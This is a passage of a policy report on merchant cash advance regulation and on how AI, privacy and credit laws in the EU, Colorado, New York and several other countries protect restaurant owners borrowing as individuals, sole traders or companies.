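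At 25%, funders would stop making most six-month advances to risky firms, as the restaurant's figures showed under the existing cap. The bill would be stricter still if the 25% works as an APR, because the funder could then charge the restaurant only about $3,060 for 120 debits, roughly half of what Borrok's formula allows. The objection that a cap would cut off credit is therefore correct for most MCA customers, and the law firm's title approvingly predicts the same result.

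Supporters of a cap have to argue that many of the firms it excludes, like the restaurant that loses money every day, are better off without the financing. A higher cap would exclude fewer firms but also protect fewer of those that can still get financing.

### Federal disclosure and the cost of complying

The Small Business Financing Disclosure Act, a federal bill, would require disclosure of APRs, finance charges, payment amounts and collateral terms nationwide and strengthen the CFPB's oversight. Small Business Majority's *Increasing Equitable Access to Capital* (2026) urges Congress to pass such a law, citing the group's own finding that 87% of small businesses supported clear disclosure of fees and terms. Congress has not done so, and the CFPB has spent 2026 narrowing its rules on business lending.

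The objection to disclosure rules is the cost of compliance, since disclosure does not make a risky advance unprofitable. Registration is cheap, at less than $6 per advance for a funder making 200 advances a year in Texas. The greater expense is keeping up with a dozen states that each require a different form. When funders asked Texas whether they could reuse Connecticut's form, the Finance Commission warned that the form's references to Connecticut law could mislead Texans. The commission also declined to write its own model form for now. Ballard Spahr notes that these differences burden small lenders and start-ups most, because they lack large legal departments. A federal form would resolve much of the complaint if it replaced the state forms, but would add to the burden if funders had to complete it as well.

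The Small Business Finance Association, an industry group that fought California's APR rule, has called for regulators to license funders, NPR reported. Licensing could keep out people with a record like Richmond Capital's, but it would not help owners see what an advance costs. Established funders would also benefit from having fewer competitors.

### The voluntary code

The Small Business Borrowers' Bill of Rights is a voluntary code of good practice for lenders, brokers and lead generators. It was written by the Responsible Business Lending Coalition, a group of lenders, investors and advocates, and its six rights cover pricing, products, underwriting, brokers, access to credit and collections. Nearly 60 companies have signed it, and nearly 50 advocacy and support organizations have endorsed it. The coalition does not oppose merchant cash advances or high prices as such, and it does not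 ask for rate caps. But it expects lenders to assess whether a firm can afford to repay, which goes further than the state disclosure laws.

A code like this avoids the objection about lost credit, because a lender that finds it too expensive can decline to sign. The funders that froze Jane's accounts or ignored requests for lower payments have no reason to join. A signatory may also lose business by disclosing its APR, since an owner comparing its 60% APR with a rival's "1.30" may think the rival is cheaper. A law requiring every funder to state an APR would remove that disadvantage for the lenders that already do.

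## Which borrowers credit and AI laws protect

The restaurant's owner might borrow $50,000 as a private person, for a new kitchen at home. The owner might instead borrow as a sole trader, who runs the restaurant without forming a company and is personally liable for its debts. Or a company might run the restaurant and take the advance, with the owner guaranteeing it. In the last two cases, a funder can run the same software on the restaurant's bank account, and the owner's savings are at risk. But most laws on automated decisions protect the private person, may protect the sole trader and leave out the company.

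### Credit scoring in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of artificial intelligence and puts heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" ones. The list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies) or give them a credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's separate ban on "social scoring" does not cover ordinary credit scoring, as long as the lender uses relevant financial data and treats people proportionately.

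The supplier of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act needs a quality management system and must put the product through a conformity assessment before selling it, according to AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*. The Act also requires suppliers to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how it works, assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants about it. A refused applicant can ask what part the system played and the main grounds for the decision. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

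These duties do not apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and support measures were not ready. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members approved the delay on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for credit scoring as December 2, 2027. Scoring systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to launch new models early and avoid significant changes afterward.

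### The sole trader and the company under the AI Act

In May 2026 the European Commission explained the high-risk list in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The guidelines describe a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to meet contractual payment obligations, and they count loans among essential services. A sole trader is a natural person, so the restaurant would probably be covered if its owner had not formed a company, though the worked examples involve only consumer credit and mortgages.

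According to a footnote on hiring, software that judges bids for a contract is not high-risk merely because a sole proprietor might submit one, as long as it does not in effect judge the person instead of the bid. A lender could similarly argue that its model judges the restaurant's cash flow and not its owner. That argument would be hard to defend if the model also used the owner's personal credit score, as lenders to small firms commonly do.

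If the borrower is a company, the credit assessment falls outside the high-risk category, because a company is not a natural person. The position is less clear when the owner gives a guarantee. A credit bureau's score of the owner can be high-risk even when another business uses it to make the decision, so the bureau would have to meet the Act's standards for that score. The funder's own model, which combines the score with the company's bank records, might not have to meet them. The guidelines' passage on credit does not cover guarantors.

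Even for natural persons, the high-risk category covers only part of what a lender's software does. It excludes a system used only to set prices, even one that draws on the results of a credit assessment, but includes a single system that both scores and prices. In the earlier pricing example, the model that raised the urgent owner's price by $10,000 would not be high-risk as long as the funder kept it separate from its default model. The European Commission also leaves out personalized marketing, collateral valuation, and software that lenders use for internal risk control to monitor borrowers for signs of distress.

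### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts lenders from making decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lender may still automate such a decision if, for example, the person explicitly consents, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to step in. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

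Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, which made it unclear who had to explain them to borrowers. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and the bureau would explain its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it just supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have to explain the score, and it wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

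In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had turned a customer away because of an assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, and handing over a formula does not achieve that, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

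The EU court's approach would fill a gap in the American rules on reasons for refusal. The restaurant in the earlier example was refused for having both low balances and daily debits. It would have passed with only one of them, but American rules don't require the lender to tell it so. Under the EU approach, a sole trader in that position could find this out, then pay off the old advance or keep more cash in the account before applying again.

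### When the owner is only a guarantor

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a restaurant run by a company has no right under it to ask why a model refused it credit. The owner still has rights over their personal data, including their personal credit record, and can obtain a copy and have mistakes corrected.

The law is unsettled on whether the owner can also demand an explanation when the company is refused credit. Both judgments involved people who had applied for themselves, and the summary at the head of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the subject as the creditworthiness of a natural person. A lender could argue that its decision was about the company and that a refusal leaves the owner with no guarantee and no debt. The owner could answer that losing the financing may mean losing a livelihood, which is serious enough for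 the right to apply.

The owner's case is strongest when the personal score alone caused the rejection. A European lender that automatically rejected companies whose owners' personal scores were below a set minimum would be drawing strongly on the score, as the SCHUFA test requires. The owner would have a much weaker case if the lender refused because of the company's overdrafts. If the loan is approved, the guarantee makes the owner personally liable, but the owner accepts that liability by signing rather than having it imposed by the lender's model.

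### Colorado's new law

No American state has copied the EU's list of high-risk systems and its duties in full, though Colorado came close with a 2024 law. The governor signed a replacement for that law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, including lending decisions.

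Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves unclear whether a sole trader is a consumer. It starts from the definition in the state's privacy law, reproduced in Public.Law's *CRS 6-1-1303*, which describes a consumer as a resident acting only in an individual or household context. The privacy law also excludes people acting in a commercial context, and the Colorado Attorney General reads it as leaving out business-to-business dealings. The 2026 law does not borrow that exclusion, and it adds "any individual whose access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado" a business evaluates in an important decision. A sole trader who applies for a loan seems to fit those words, but a company doesn't because it is not an individual.

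The state's draft rules also favor covering sole traders. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define a lending service as the extension of credit or a loan, whatever the borrower uses it for. An earlier bill, *SB25-318*, would have covered only credit for personal, family or household purposes, but the 2026 law has no such limit. In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, asked the state to add that limit to the rules, which suggests that business credit is not already clearly excluded. AFSA, a lenders' association, likewise listed small-business loans as possibly within the law's scope in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking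 Comments* (2026).

One clause supports the opposite reading. It says the privacy law's commercial exclusion does not apply to the right to correct inaccurate data, and lenders can argue that this would be pointless unless the exclusion applied to the other rights. On either reading, a sole trader has a stronger claim to the right to correct data than to the law's other rights. If software mistook a restaurant customer's Zelle payments for the owner's own money, for example, the owner could ask the lender to fix the record, but the lender would not have to change a prediction or score itself.

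If Colorado's law covers sole traders, it would protect the restaurant's owner better than Regulation B, which makes the owner ask for reasons in writing. The lender would have to explain a software-influenced refusal within 30 days without being asked. The draft rules would also require the lender to disclose the main reasons, the owner's score and any inferences behind the score. In one example, a tenant who must pay a larger deposit learns that a risk model scored them 82 out of 100. SIFMA objects that the law does not authorize such detail and that disclosing it could help fraudsters beat the models.

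The owner could then ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". SIFMA argues that reviewing lending decisions is never commercially reasonable. The draft rules would give the lender 45 days to finish a review, which is too long to help an owner who needs the money for that week's payroll.

Colorado's law goes further than the EU's on price. An "adverse outcome" can include a materially worse price than similar consumers get, if the price is likely to limit, delay or fundamentally alter the consumer's access to the service. In the earlier example, the owner who needs money urgently pays $10,000 more than an equally risky owner who can wait. The funder would argue that the urgent owner got the money at once, so the price did not limit access. Even if the owner won, they would get only a notice and perhaps a review,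 because the law does not cap prices.

A broker could also easily stay outside the law, because marketing and "differentiated product recommendations" do not count as important decisions. A broker whose tool steers the restaurant toward a merchant cash advance (MCA) may therefore not have to give notice. The funder can also argue that it bought future sales and extended no credit, which again raises the question of whether an MCA is a loan or a sale.

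Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties. Until 2030, a business that breaks them usually gets 60 days to fix the violation before the state can sue. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. Final rules are due by January 1, and the state scheduled its hearing on the draft for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

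Owners can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the 2026 law makes suppliers of scoring software liable for their share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party, so a vendor that sells a biased model cannot use its contracts to make funders pay for its share.

### New York's pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, applies to pricing rather than credit decisions. A business that sets an individual price using an algorithm and the customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

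The restaurant's owner would probably not get this notice in any of the three cases. As enacted, the law protects people buying for personal, family or household use, which leaves out both the sole trader and the company. It also exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial-privacy law, so an owner borrowing for a home kitchen would probably not get the notice either.

The notice would help a business borrower only a little. It would not show which data raised the price, or by how much, and an owner with one offer has no other price to compare it with. It could prompt some owners to ask for a second quote, and funders would find it harder to deny that they personalize prices.

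### Four countries that use credit law

Some countries protect small firms through lending and contract laws that apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. The table shows how four of these countries would treat the restaurant's $50,000 if the contract counted as credit.

| Country | Restaurant as sole trader | Restaurant as company | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Too large for the licensing rules, but a court can review unfairness | Neither | Licensed lenders; courts can reduce a debt |
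| India | Covered | Covered | Yearly cost in a standard statement, and time to decide |
| Australia | Covered | Covered | Courts can strike out unfair terms, but not the price |
| Kenya | Covered if borrowed by app | Covered if borrowed by app | Licensed lenders; limits on debt collection |

Britain's Consumer Credit Act of 1974 treats sole traders and partnerships of two or three people as individuals. A lender that offers one of them £25,000 or less for business needs a license from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and must follow its lending rules. A $50,000 loan to a restaurant would be well over that limit, so these rules wouldn't cover it. The limit also gives lenders an incentive to offer slightly more than £25,000 to an owner who needs slightly less.

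The 1974 act's separate rules on unfair credit relationships have no such ceiling. A court can examine the terms of a loan to an individual and how the lender used them, then reduce the debt or change the contract. A sole trader borrowing at 115% APR could use these rules, though bringing a case would cost money. An owner who guarantees a company's loan can't, because the borrower is the company. The Federation of Small Businesses complained to the FCA in December 2023 about lenders' demands for personal guarantees, but most of the lending involved was outside the regulator's powers.

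India's disclosure rules depend little on whether the borrower is a company. Since October 2024 the Reserve Bank of India has required the lenders it regulates to give a "key facts statement" for new term loans to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, as well as to households. The statement includes an APR that reflects fees. For loans of a week or more, the borrower has at least three working days to accept, so a salesperson can't threaten that the offer will expire by the end of the call. Joshua Esnard's pitches, which promised approval in an hour, relied on a quick decision.

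Under the 2025 digital lending rules of India's central bank, an app that works with several lenders must show the borrower all the matching offers, with their APRs, in an unbiased way. Owners who can compare prices are less exposed to the Diamond paradox. Lenders also may not raise a credit limit unless the borrower asks, whereas Slope promises limits that can rise with a seller's cash flow. Borrowers usually have at least a day to cancel by returning the money and paying for the time they had it. The rules bind banks and registered finance companies, but India has had persistent trouble with unlicensed apps.

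Australia's consumer credit code does not cover business loans, but its law on unfair contract terms covers standard-form contracts with firms that have fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in turnover. Financial contracts are covered only if the price is A$5 million or less. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would harm the weaker one and is not reasonably necessary to protect the stronger one. Courts could already strike out such terms, and since November 2023 they can also impose large penalties.

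An Australian court could examine whether two clauses in the restaurant's funding contract are unfair. One lets the funder refuse to lower the debit, and the other makes the whole balance due after a minor breach. In 2020 the Federal Court struck out one-sided default and variation clauses in Bendigo and Adelaide Bank's small-business contracts. But a court can't rule that the $15,000 markup is unfair, because the law exempts the upfront price if the lender disclosed it. A guarantee that the owner signs separately may also be harder to challenge.

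Kenya first regulated the conduct of app lenders. Under regulations issued in 2022, the Central Bank of Kenya reviews digital lenders' business models, owners and treatment of customers before licensing them. Lenders may not threaten borrowers or use their phone contacts to shame them in front of family and customers. A law passed in December 2024 extended licensing to other lenders that take no deposits. These rules most help market traders who borrow by phone to buy stock, and would do less for a restaurant whose funder can withdraw payments from its bank account without pressuring the owner.

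### A fair score for a harmful advance

AI rules could help most with unexplained refusals and with scores that treat some groups wrongly. On bias, the EU has an advantage over the United States. The AI Act lets the supplier of a high-risk system use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias under strict conditions, and Orrick reports that the 2026 changes extend the legal basis for some of this work. American lenders generally can't ask business applicants about race. A European supplier could therefore look for the kind of error found in the audit of American personal loans, where a model overestimated the risk of lending to women. But the duty to look for such errors would not cover a model used only for companies, even if women ran many of them.

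These laws treat refusal as the harm, but owners in this market are more often harmed by being approved. Colorado requires a notice after an adverse outcome, which does not include approval at the price everyone pays. The AI Act would require a lender to estimate a sole trader's default risk accurately and with human oversight. It would not stop the lender from approving a merchant cash advance to a restaurant with a 40% chance of failing, and at the prices charged for these advances, that can still be profitable for the lender.

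The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, protects only people borrowing for private purposes. Lenders may grant consumer credit only if their assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, and the consumer can ask for human involvement in an automated assessment. A restaurant owner would have these protections when borrowing for a home kitchen but not when borrowing the same sum for the restaurant, whether as a sole trader or through a company.

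Daily debits and personal guarantees fall even further outside the scope of AI rules, because they come from the contract and not from a model. Australia's rules on unfair terms and a British court's power to reopen a sole trader's loan can still apply to these clauses, because neither requires proof that software was involved.

AI rules could still help indirectly by creating records. Colorado will require lenders to keep records for three years to prove that they followed the law, and the EU will require high-risk systems to log what they do. An investigator who suspected a funder of charging desperate owners more would need these records. But both duties depend on a decision about an individual, so there would be the fewest records on the companies that borrow most of the money.

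Lawmakers have reasons to exclude companies from these protections. Privacy law grew out of human rights, and a company has no private life. Extending every duty to business lending would also raise costs for small lenders that give firms credit on fair terms. But when the owner guarantees the debt, a company differs from a sole trader mostly in paperwork. A lender that wanted to avoid the AI Act's duties, or the British rules for sole traders, could ask the restaurant's owner to form a company before signing. Forming one takes a few days and costs little, and an owner who guaranteed the debt would still owe the same $65,000.
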